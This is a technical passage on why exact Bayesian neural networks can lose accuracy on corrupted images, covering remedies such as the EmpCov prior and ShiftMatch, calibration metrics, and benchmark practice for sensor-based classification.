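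| Method | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single standard network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Langevin sampling from random subsets | 89.3% | 78.8% |

The most faithful method had the best accuracy on clean images and the worst on corrupted ones. Similarly, on corrupted images, a refined version of the Langevin sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on more predicted classes than the plain version did (80.9% versus 78.0%) but was less accurate, at 76.4%.

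To find the cause, Izmailov and colleagues turned to smaller networks, which they could sample in a few hours. One had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit has a weight for every input. On MNIST they also tested a network without convolution. They sampled 90 networks in each case and compared their average with a MAP network and an ensemble of ten.

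The convolutional network did worst on MNIST digits with fog or added brightness. With a Laplace prior (more sharply peaked at zero and heavier-tailed than a Gaussian), its accuracy fell to random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. With a Gaussian prior, it classified 32.7% of digits correctly under heavy Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks did worse than even the single MAP network on all four kinds of noise. They did best on digits that were rotated, shifted, sheared or rescaled.

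### Weights that the data never touch

The explanation starts with the always-black corner pixels of MNIST, whose weights keep their prior distribution. The proof is short. Let w₁ be the weight between such a pixel and one unit in the first layer, and w₂ the list of all other weights. On every training image the network multiplies w₁ by zero, so the likelihood depends on w₂ alone. If the prior treats the two as independent, Bayes' theorem gives

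p(w₁, w₂ | D) = p(w₁) × [p(D | w₂) p(w₂) / p(D)]

The bracket doesn't contain w₁, so the posterior for w₁ is the prior, p(w₁). The MAP network uses the most probable value of w₁, which is zero for the usual priors.

Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and noise gives each of these pixels a value of 0.5 or −0.5. The noise then adds a random term to the unit's input, with variance 100 × 0.1² × 0.5² = 0.25 and standard deviation 0.5. A unit that would normally receive 0.3 receives a negative input in about 27% of the sampled networks, and its ReLU outputs zero. The MAP network's weights on these pixels are zero, so the noise does not change its output.

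Averaging many sampled networks doesn't cancel these errors. In a linear model it would, because the random terms average to zero and leave the same mean prediction as the MAP solution. But a ReLU removes negative values and keeps positive ones, so the noise no longer averages to zero. A unit whose input would normally be zero has an average output of 0.2 with the noise, and later layers receive that shifted value. Izmailov and colleagues also proved that if the disturbance is strong enough and one class has a clear lead, the class a sampled network predicts depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image.

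### Pixels that always move together

Few camera pixels are black in every frame, but the argument also holds under a much weaker condition. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the predictions, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. If one of these pixels fails and reads 0 while its neighbour reads 1, each sampled network adds half of that random difference to the unit's input. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, this term has a standard deviation of 0.07. In the MAP network the two weights are equal, so the term is zero.

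The general result covers any fixed linear relation among the pixels:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀ for every training image

Rotating the axes does not change an independent Gaussian prior with the same width for every weight. We can therefore rotate them until one axis measures how far an image departs from this relation. That input is zero for every training image, so the proof for black pixels applies to its weight.

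Nearly constant combinations cause almost the same trouble. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior standard deviation of a weight along one direction is

1 / √(1/s² + nv/σ²)

where s is the prior standard deviation, n the number of images, v the mean square of the input in that direction, and σ² the variance of the noise in the answers. With s = 0.1, σ = 1 and 50,000 images, a direction with v = 0.02 has a posterior standard deviation of 0.03. With v = 0.00002 it is 0.0995, practically the prior.

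Two experiments support this account. In the first, Izmailov and colleagues projected first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training data, the independent directions in which images vary. Along the components with the least variation, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. In the second, they added noise only along the 50 components with the least variation, which hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the MAP network. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variation.

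The size of the training set also matters, because with fewer images the inputs stay constant along more directions. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network classified 53.4% of clean test digits correctly and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000, the two were equally accurate.

### Filters, fog and brightness

A convolutional filter slides over the whole image, so a black corner doesn't leave any of its weights undetermined. Weights are undetermined only if the small patches under the filter obey a linear relation. Shifting a digit produces much the same patches, which explains why shifts did little damage. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, including those in which the training patches were constant.

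Fog and brightness do their damage by raising the mean pixel value, by 0.89 and 1.44 standard deviations respectively in the MNIST tests. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's response everywhere in the image by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. The vertical-edge filter of the earlier examples is unaffected because its weights add up to zero. But if the training images leave the sum undetermined, a 5-by-5 filter with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 per weight has a sum with a standard deviation of 0.5. The extra brightness then shifts the filter's whole output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.72. A large negative shift pushes every value below zero, and the next ReLU sets them all to zero. The network in these tests had only six filters in its first layer, so losing even one does substantial harm.

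### Why cruder approximations often escape

Deep ensembles avoid this problem because each member is roughly a MAP network, with small weights in the directions that the training data don't determine. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from one such network. Both methods depend on weight decay or small starting weights to keep those weights small. When Izmailov and colleagues trained without weight decay, smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions.

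Variational inference with independent Gaussians escapes through its own weakness. As in the earlier fog example, independent Gaussians can't fix the sum of two weights while leaving their difference free, so they lose most of the random difference. In fog that removed a useful warning, but here it protects the prediction. They have no such protection for a pixel that is always black, because its weight is undetermined on its own and an independent Gaussian can match the prior exactly. The results for the network without convolution, trained on MNIST, fit this account fairly well:

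| Images | MAP | Independent Gaussians | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

By the same reasoning, a last-layer Laplace approximation should avoid the problem in the first layer, because it leaves the filters at their trained values. These methods, which need less computation than exact Bayesian inference, are therefore less prone to this failure. If one of them scores well on corrupted images, that is no evidence that exact inference would do as well.

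### Cold posteriors

One way to limit random weights is to sharpen the posterior. A cold posterior raises it to a power greater than one:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1

A cold posterior at temperature T multiplies the standard deviation by √T for any weight that still has its Gaussian prior. At T = 0.01, the random term in the example with 100 black pixels falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Accuracy improved on several kinds of noise, as expected. But on MNIST the cold posterior did worse on brightness and stripes, and the average over all corruptions barely changed.

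Cold posteriors were earlier proposed as a fix for poor accuracy on clean data. Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian networks need them to beat ordinary training. The study of the 20-layer ResNet found that the effect largely disappears without data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image. These copies act like extra data that the likelihood doesn't properly account for, so some sharpening of the posterior may be reasonable when engineers use them. But a temperature chosen on clean images may not suit noisy ones.

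### A prior that follows the images

Changing the shape of the prior doesn't solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplace and two other families on MNIST at several widths, and all did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Their remedy, EmpCov (for "empirical covariance"), makes the prior narrow in exactly those directions where the training images don't vary:

first-layer weights ~ Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance αΣ + εI

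Here Σ is the covariance of the training pixels, or of the training patches for a convolutional layer. The constant α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. In directions where the training data don't vary, only ε remains. With ε = 0.0001, each weight attached to a black pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the random term again falls to 0.05. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

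EmpCov raised the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, but made little difference under fog or brightness changes. A separate prior designed for those two corruptions, which pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, helped greatly with both but not with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov made the Bayesian network competitive with the ensemble, although it was still less accurate than the MAP network on images with reduced contrast.

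EmpCov assumes that whatever varies most in the training images is useful. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but were absent during testing. The network without convolution got 90.8% right with a Gaussian prior and 87.0% with EmpCov. EmpCov did worse because the misleading pixels varied a lot, so it allowed them large weights. A warehouse dataset in which each product always lies on the same coloured shelf could mislead it in the same way.

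### Repairing a network that is already trained

EmpCov has to be in place before sampling begins, which rules it out for an engineer who already has an expensive set of sampled networks. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, correct the images and features instead of the weights. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of test images and gives it the same statistics as the training set, at every layer. For a single feature x the correction is

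x′ = (x − test mean) × (training spread / test spread) + training mean

If a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and fog reduces these to 3 and 1, ShiftMatch changes a foggy value of 5 to 18. It also matches how neighbouring positions vary together. With enough images, this can undo Gaussian blur exactly, because blur weakens each spatial frequency by a fixed factor that can be estimated from the statistics. ShiftMatch leaves training images unchanged, so the posterior stays the same and the existing samples remain valid.

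Wang and Aitchison applied it to the ResNet samples from 2021. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

| Corruption level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 5.2 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Single standard network | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 13.1 |

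The correction removed the Bayesian network's disadvantage, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then performed about as well as the ensemble. A simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel (the output of one filter) gained 21.9 of the 24.6 points at the highest level.

ShiftMatch's need for a batch of test images is a drawback on a vehicle. In a test on ImageNet, the team computed the test statistics from 1,000 images. A camera at 30 frames per second needs 33 seconds to collect that many, and consecutive frames are so alike that they contain far less information than 1,000 separate photographs. ShiftMatch might suit a slowly ageing sensor or a foggy morning, but it will adjust too late for glare at the exit of a tunnel. The gains also shrank when only half the batch was corrupted. In dense fog, the spread of a feature is close to zero, so the formula multiplies the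 remaining variation by a large factor, and much of that variation may be sensor noise.

### Does reported doubt make up for lost accuracy?

Well-calibrated confidence could limit the harm from the Bayesian network's 44% accuracy, but it makes up for a 25-point accuracy deficit only when the other network is extremely overconfident. Log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the right class, measures accuracy and calibration together. Suppose a network with ten classes is right 44% of the time, always with 44% confidence, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. It is perfectly calibrated and has a log-likelihood of −1.92. A network that spreads its remaining probability the same way but is right 69% of the time scores better (−1.65) if its confidence is always 95%, and worse (−2.12) if its confidence is always 99%.

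With the small network on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average beat the MAP network on log-likelihood and calibration error across all corruptions combined. It did worse on both under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, and the ensemble was much better than either under heavy corruption. For the larger ResNet, the Bayesian log-likelihood at the highest corruption level was on average slightly worse than the MAP network's. Izmailov and colleagues add that a network shouldn't be highly uncertain about an image that people still recognise easily. The ensemble's results support this, since it beat the MAP network on both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

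Across the corruption levels, Wang and Aitchison found the lowest calibration error with the ensemble and the highest accuracy with ShiftMatch. They warn that calibration errors are hard to compare between methods whose accuracy differs so much.

The ResNet samples that failed on pixelated images were slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unknown objects when the task was to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers. Their AUROC was 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble and 0.991 for the specialised Mahalanobis detector. ShiftMatch did no clear harm to detection, although it could have hidden what makes such pictures unusual. In Wang and Aitchison's own runs, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.874 to 0.920 and lowered it for CIFAR-100 from 0.851 to 0.848.

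### Nothing forces uncertainty to grow away from the data

The undetermined weights make the sampled networks disagree, but Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, ask why anyone should expect disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a learner that considers only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, no disagreement remains at any input, however strange. Neural networks can represent vastly more functions, but the architecture and the prior over weights together induce a prior over functions, which determines which functions are plausible and where uncertainty grows.

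The argument is easiest to follow with Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions. A kernel is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, and very wide Bayesian neural networks behave like Gaussian processes with particular kernels. With the RBF kernel, the covariance between two outputs depends only on the distance between their inputs and fades quickly as that distance grows. Uncertainty then starts high everywhere and falls only near data. For example, with a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and one training point measured with a noise variance of 0.02, the remaining variance is 0.02 at that point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3.

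The kernel of a ReLU network behaves differently. In the simplest case, a network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so one training image determines the output for every positive multiple of that image. With the same noise, the remaining variance at half the image's strength is 0.005, a quarter of its value at the training image, so fog that moves every pixel halfway towards zero would make this network more certain.

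For real networks, which have constants, Henning and colleagues relied on small experiments with points in a plane. When the data formed two rings, only the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the centre and in the gap between them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ordinary ReLU networks gave similar results to the infinitely wide version, so a poor approximation didn't cause the low uncertainty there. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, then trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of digits. It was more certain about one picture of clothing than about one of the test digits. They had picked the clothing picture with the lowest uncertainty and the test digit with the highest, so the example proves that the ranges overlap but not how often such mistakes happen. Klein's small network separated clothing from digits almost perfectly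 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which shows that Bayesian networks can do well at this, though they aren't guaranteed to.

D'Angelo and Henning also see a conflict between accuracy and caution. On data from a repeating wave, a prior that allows only periodic functions cut the test error from 0.029 with the RBF kernel to 0.014. Predictions also stayed confident far from the data, because under this prior the wave continues. EmpCov has a similar trade-off. It makes the network ignore patterns that never varied in training, which is right for noise in a black corner. If such a pattern belongs to an unknown object, the same prior removes some of the disagreement that could have shown that the input was unfamiliar.

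Engineers can instead specify the functions they want and search for weights or a prior that match them. These methods enforce the match on a chosen set of inputs, and D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing that set to training on examples of unfamiliar data. The chosen inputs help only if the engineer has correctly guessed what kinds of images the camera will produce.

### What an engineer can check

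High accuracy on clean images is weak evidence that the prior is safe. In the ResNet study, a wide range of prior widths gave good accuracy on clean images, and D'Angelo and Henning show two priors that fit the same data well but give very different uncertainty away from it. An engineer therefore has to compare priors on corrupted images, with a MAP network and a small ensemble as baselines.

Projecting the first layer's sampled weights onto the principal components of the data takes little compute and can reveal a weakness to noise. If the weights are as widely spread as the prior along components where the data barely vary, noise in those directions will reach the later layers. Adding artificial noise along only those components then shows how much it harms the network's predictions.

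D'Angelo and Henning propose a test for the opposite fault, unwarranted confidence. The engineer has a program search for inputs on which the sampled networks agree, then inspects them, rather than collecting strange images and hoping to cover every kind. If many of these inputs don't resemble the training images, low uncertainty is not a sign that an image is familiar.

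## Testing confidence on corrupted data

A clean test set gives almost no information about a network's confidence on foggy images, so engineers corrupt the test images and measure how the network responds. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual benchmark, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to standard image collections, each at five levels of severity. The CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, has 19 types of corruption.

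### A test procedure

1. Split the data by recording, vehicle or site, so that neighbouring frames from one drive never appear in both the training and the test set.
2. Divide the corruptions into a development group and a final group, and keep the final group out of training. Divide them by family, because two kinds of random noise are nearly the same test.
3. Train the network and choose the prior, dropout rate and temperature with clean images and the development group only. Then change nothing.
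4. Apply each final corruption to the same test images in steps, from barely visible to almost unreadable.
5. Record accuracy, negative log-likelihood, expected calibration error and the ranking of errors, separately for each corruption and level.
6. Repeat this for several training runs. Include a standard network, a temperature-scaled copy of it and a small ensemble as baselines.

The second step is easy to neglect, as the earlier test of the Mahalanobis detector showed.

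The fifth step matters because calibration errors in opposite directions cancel when the data are pooled. If a network always has 90% confidence and is right on 98% of clear frames and 82% of foggy ones, its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each is 90%, and its measured calibration error is zero.

### The measures, worked on ten frames

Take a network that decides whether a foggy frame shows a pedestrian. On ten frames it gives these answers:

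| Confidence | Frames | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 8 points |
| 55% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 22 points |

Accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − mean confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. For the ten frames, this gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.3 × 21.7 = 17 percentage points.

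Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the usual training loss, averaged here over the test frames. A right answer at 95% confidence contributes 0.05, while the wrong answer at 95% contributes 3.0, because the network gave the correct class only 5%. That one mistake accounts for about 40% of the total over the ten frames. The average is 0.731, which is worse than the 0.693 a program would score by giving every frame 50%, even though the network is right more often than not.

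The Brier score penalizes such mistakes less severely. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). The ten frames average 0.481, slightly better than the 0.5 that constant 50% predictions would get. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note that NLL and the Brier score are both "proper scoring rules", meaning that a network gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a useless classifier can have a perfect ECE.

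The last measure is how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is again usually summarized by AUROC, here the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one, with ties counting as half. The ten frames contain 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer is more uncertain in 13 pairs and seven are ties, so the AUROC is 16.5/24, or 0.69. With two classes, temperature scaling can reduce the 17-point calibration error but can't change the AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the frames by uncertainty.

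ECE is unreliable on small test sets. With 15 groups of 100 images and a true accuracy near 80% in each, the measured accuracy of each group varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 3 points. An engineer with a few hundred foggy frames should use fewer groups and add error bars.

Brier scores can mislead in a different way, because some researchers divide them by the number of classes and others don't. Ovadia and colleagues divide, while Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) state in *GEM-FI* that they do not. They report a score of 1.27 (multiplied by 100) for one version of their CIFAR-10 network, against 14.27 for a rival. That version misclassifies 6.66% of images. When it is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the undivided score for that image is at least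 0.5, and the average over all images, multiplied by 100, can't be below 3.3. The 1.27 therefore makes sense only if it was divided by the ten classes, and the caption of another table in the paper does mention this division. The undivided score would be 12.7, so the improvement on 14.27 is modest rather than elevenfold.

### Recognising fog is not the same as recognising mistakes

Many papers test whether uncertainty separates clean images from corrupted ones. This test is reasonable for checking a sensor, but its results can differ completely from those of a test of whether uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

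A perfect error detector gives every wrong answer an uncertainty of 1 and every right answer 0. If the network is right on 95% of clean frames and 85% of lightly fogged ones, this detector has an AUROC of 1 for errors but only 0.55 for telling foggy frames from clean ones, which is barely better than guessing. Most foggy frames get the right answer and therefore an uncertainty of 0, just like most clean frames. A perfect fog detector has an AUROC of 1 for fog and 0.64 for errors over the two sets together, but it is no better than chance at finding errors among the foggy frames alone.

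*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) tests how well confidence separates clean from corrupted images on CIFAR-10-C. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). If a program flags every image whose score is beyond a cutoff, precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that is flagged. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, guessing scores about 50 out of 100.

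| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax confidence | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Flexible evidential network | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Ni and colleagues' method | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

The two newer methods train a single network to output a range of plausible class probabilities instead of one set, and they need only one pass per image. They add between two and five points, which is a real gain but small compared with the effect of severity. The figures for the first two rows come from an earlier paper, not from a new side-by-side run.

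The low score of 56 at the mildest level may be roughly what a good network should get. Mohammed and colleagues argue that a mildly corrupted image often still contains enough evidence for its class, so uncertainty need not rise. Their own method's results fit this reading. It scored 92.6 in the test with house numbers as unknown objects, against 85.5 for the same competing method as before. But at the second level of corruption it scored 59.4, below the 61.9 of plain softmax.

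AUPR also needs care because the score for random guessing depends on the relative sizes of the groups. When Ni and colleagues rank right answers above wrong ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, Monte Carlo dropout scores 97.2 and their method 99.2. A random order would already score about 82.8 for dropout and 92.0 for the new method, because those are the percentages of images each network classifies correctly. Measured from these baselines, dropout covers 83% of the distance to a perfect ranking and the new method 90%. The difference was far larger on unknown objects, with dropout scoring 51.4 and the new method 91.7 on house numbers.

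An ensemble of ten networks was slightly better than the new method at ranking its mistakes (99.5) but worse at recognising house numbers (86.9). The choice between them depends on what the uncertainty will be used for.

### Calibration on clean data does not carry over

The 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They compared a standard network, a temperature-scaled copy, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, versions that treat only the last layer as uncertain, and deep ensembles of ten networks. The image networks had 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. They tested each method on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

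Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption became more severe. Under mild corruption, calibration errors were small and similar across methods. Under stronger corruption, the calibration of temperature scaling, which was fitted on clean validation images, deteriorated markedly. It was still better calibrated than the uncorrected network, but ensembles and dropout tended to do better. Ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration under heavy corruption.

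The team doubled the number of filters in the standard and dropout networks, but this didn't help at medium or high severity, which suggests that the ensemble's advantage there doesn't come simply from ten networks having more weights than one. Enlarging the ensemble to as many as 50 members brought some improvement, but five were enough for most of it, which is useful when there is a tight limit on delay.

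Methods that did poorly on one test sometimes did well on another. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the normal test set but by far the best Brier score once the shift was large. Choosing a method by its accuracy on clean data would have ruled it out. On images of house numbers, the temperature-scaled network trained on CIFAR-10 made the most uncertain predictions of all the methods, although its calibration had held up poorly on corrupted images.

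*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann et al., 2023) extended the comparison from artificially corrupted data to WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occurred in practice, and covered more kinds of network. It also used a signed calibration error, which shows whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Ordinary ECE does not distinguish the two, but in a vehicle overconfidence means driving on in error, while underconfidence means stopping unnecessarily. Methods that combine several separately trained solutions often improved accuracy and calibration, though the size of the improvement depended on the task and the architecture.

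The sampler that approximated the posterior most closely did worst on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so a closer approximation is not necessarily safer. The successful methods average over separate solutions, and most of these methods are fairly crude forms of Bayesian inference.

### Gaussian-process attention in 2026

Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on CIFAR-10-C in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, using transformers rather than convolutional networks. The layer that relates image patches to each other normally returns one fixed result, but their version treats this result as the output of a Gaussian process, with a mean and a variance. They trained all the networks only on clean images. The table gives the result on clean images, followed by the average over all 19 corruptions at the highest level.

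| Network | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 71.5% → 50.3% | 0.84 → 1.72 | 6.5 → 20.9 points |
| SNGP | 72.7% → 50.8% | 0.81 → 1.75 | 6.3 → 20.7 points |
| Older Gaussian-process attention | 66.5% → 44.1% | 0.95 → 1.77 | 2.5 → 16.1 points |
| New method | 75.9% → 51.4% | 0.71 → 1.61 | 4.6 → 16.0 points |

If the calibration error is all overconfidence, the standard network's average confidence fell from 78% to about 71% on corrupted data, while its accuracy fell from 72% to 50%. Confidence should have fallen as much as accuracy, but it fell only about a third as much. Under the same assumption, the new method's confidence fell from roughly 81% to 67%, about half as much as its accuracy.

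The last two rows show why one measure isn't enough. At the highest corruption level, SNGP and the older method have almost the same ECE, but the older method's accuracy is seven percentage points lower and its NLL is clearly worse.

The new method leads by a modest margin at every level of corruption. The networks are small, and their accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. The corruption test didn't include an ensemble, so it doesn't show whether the new layer can replace one.

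Mahfoozi and colleagues also added noise to only 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird. The network still predicted "bird", and the extra variance was concentrated around the damaged patches. This is a single example, but a map of the variance could be more useful than one number for the whole image when a camera has glare in one corner of the frame.

### Sensor recordings with real shifts

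There is less evidence for other sensors, but one recent study is unusually thorough. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) classified rodent sleep from three channels of electrical signals. A network labels each four-second segment as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

The team trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested on 36 more from other animals. They then tested on five groups with real rather than simulated changes: narcoleptic mice, three groups of mice from other laboratories, and a group of rats. Several things changed at once, including the equipment and channel placement. They tried nine ways of approximating or averaging over the posterior with two architectures, one purely convolutional and one that adds a recurrent layer, which carries information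 from one moment to the next.

Each line of the table compares a standard network with the best of the nine methods on that line. Picking the best method after seeing the results makes averaging look somewhat better than it is. Macro F1 is an accuracy measure that gives each sleep stage equal weight. The last line is explained below.

| On shifted recordings | Convolutional: standard | Best | With recurrent layer: standard | Best |
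|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Brier score × 100 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| Recognising shifted recordings (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Recognising artifacts (AUROC) | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Recognising disagreement between human scorers (AUROC) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Error left after rejecting uncertain answers | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.036 |

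The best gains in macro F1 on familiar mice were only 2.2 and 1.4 points, so averaging helped mostly under shift. Methods that combine ten separately trained networks did best overall. Temperature scaling again helped little, lowering the convolutional network's Brier score from 24.2 to 23.9.

The last-layer Laplace approximation gave the same results as the standard network, to the reported precision, on both familiar and shifted recordings. Treating only the last layer as uncertain can apparently leave too little spread to change the predictions. This is a concern for engineers who can't retrain their networks, since they are the most likely to choose this method.

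Artifacts, the stretches of signal that human scorers marked as disturbed, are the closest match to data from a corrupted sensor. The standard convolutional network scored 0.44 on them, below chance, so it tended to be more confident on disturbed signals than on good ones. A deep ensemble raised the score only to 0.51. Langevin sampling scored highest, at 0.66.

The last line of the table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve. The curve plots the error rate among the answers that remain as the most uncertain ones are rejected first, and the area averages that error rate over all shares kept. For the convolutional network, the deep ensemble almost halved the area, to 0.027, despite being nearly useless on artifacts. Some of that improvement comes from its higher accuracy rather than from better ranking of answers by uncertainty. With the recurrent architecture, the method that was best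 at finding artifacts had the same area as the standard network.

A model that assigns poor probabilities can still be good at detecting shifted data. Spindle, an older sleep-scoring tool, detected shifted recordings better than any of the Bayesian methods, with an AUROC of 0.88, although its log-likelihood on those recordings was much worse. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that engineers must validate uncertainty estimates for the specific decision they will support. Their evidence for this is strong, but four of the five shifted groups have only four to eight recordings, and the team drew its ensembles from a shared pool of 20 networks, which makes the error bars too narrow.

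*Robust Decision-Making in the Internet of Battlefield Things Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Jalaian and colleagues, 2021) directly compares a standard and a Bayesian convolutional network on sound. Both networks had four convolutional layers, and the Bayesian one used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The team took 223 recordings of passing vehicles from three microphones, about ten hours in total, and turned them into images of frequency against time. They held out 40% of the recordings in each of seven splits.

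One of the nine vehicle types made up only 1.5% of the data, and the researchers penalized errors on it 100 times as heavily as any others. They found that the standard network was overconfident, which led to bad decisions about the rare vehicle. The recordings are noisy, but the researchers did not corrupt them at increasing levels, so the experiment tests the effect of rare classes more than that of failing microphones. Repeating it with several levels of wind noise or a dead channel would take little computing power, because the Bayesian network fits on a single graphics card.

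### How far to trust a ranking of methods

Published rankings may not apply to a small project. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on 30 to 500 examples, drawing 50 different training sets for each size. Each task was to predict a number from a short list of measurements, with no images or distribution shift. The researchers scored the whole predicted distribution against the true value, and lower scores were better.

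On artificial data, the probability that dropout was truly better than an ensemble was 1.4% with 30 training examples and practically 100% with 50. On a dataset of building energy use, it was practically 100% with 50 examples and 1.9% with 200. On a concrete strength dataset, it was 45% with 200 examples and still below 95% with 500.

A single experiment may also fail to show which method is better on average. With 50 artificial examples, dropout scored 0.192 on average and the ensemble 0.206, a gap of 0.014. The scores varied between training sets with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. If two engineers each train one method on their own 50 examples, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of √(0.015² + 0.017²) = 0.023, and the better method comes out ahead only about 73% of the time. Zhan and colleagues define the "minimum detectable difference" as the gap that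 would show up in 80% of repeats. By the same calculation, it is about 0.019 here, which is larger than the actual gap.

The large image comparisons use far more training data, so their rankings should be more stable than this one. But an engineer with only a few hundred labelled images should repeat the comparison with different training subsets, and choose the method that needs less compute if the ranking keeps changing.

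### Simulated and physical damage

When software corrupts an image, the clean and damaged versions show exactly the same scene, so any change in confidence must come from the damage. But the simulated damage may differ from real sensor damage in important ways.

A realistic simulation of fog needs the distance to the object shown in each pixel, because fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more. An object at distance d keeps a fraction of its contrast equal to about exp(−βd), where β measures the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, an object at 20 metres keeps 55% of its contrast and one at 80 metres keeps only 9%. Blending the whole image with grey to halve its contrast is about right for the nearer object but far too mild for the farther one.

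Simulated noise and dead pixels have a similar problem, because test software usually alters the finished image, whereas a real fault occurs in the sensor, before the camera fills in missing colours, smooths and compresses the image. One dead sensor element can therefore affect several pixels in the finished image. The fault also stays in the same place in every frame, so averaging ten frames cuts independent random noise by a factor of about three but doesn't remove the dead pixel. Glare makes many cameras shorten their exposure, which darkens the rest of the scene.

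*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tests detectors on 27 simulated corruptions of camera and lidar data. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so glare and fog affect it differently from a camera. Detectors that used only cameras were very vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined the two sensors were more robust. The results cover detection accuracy, however, and a detector that stays accurate on corrupted data may still give unreliable confidence scores.

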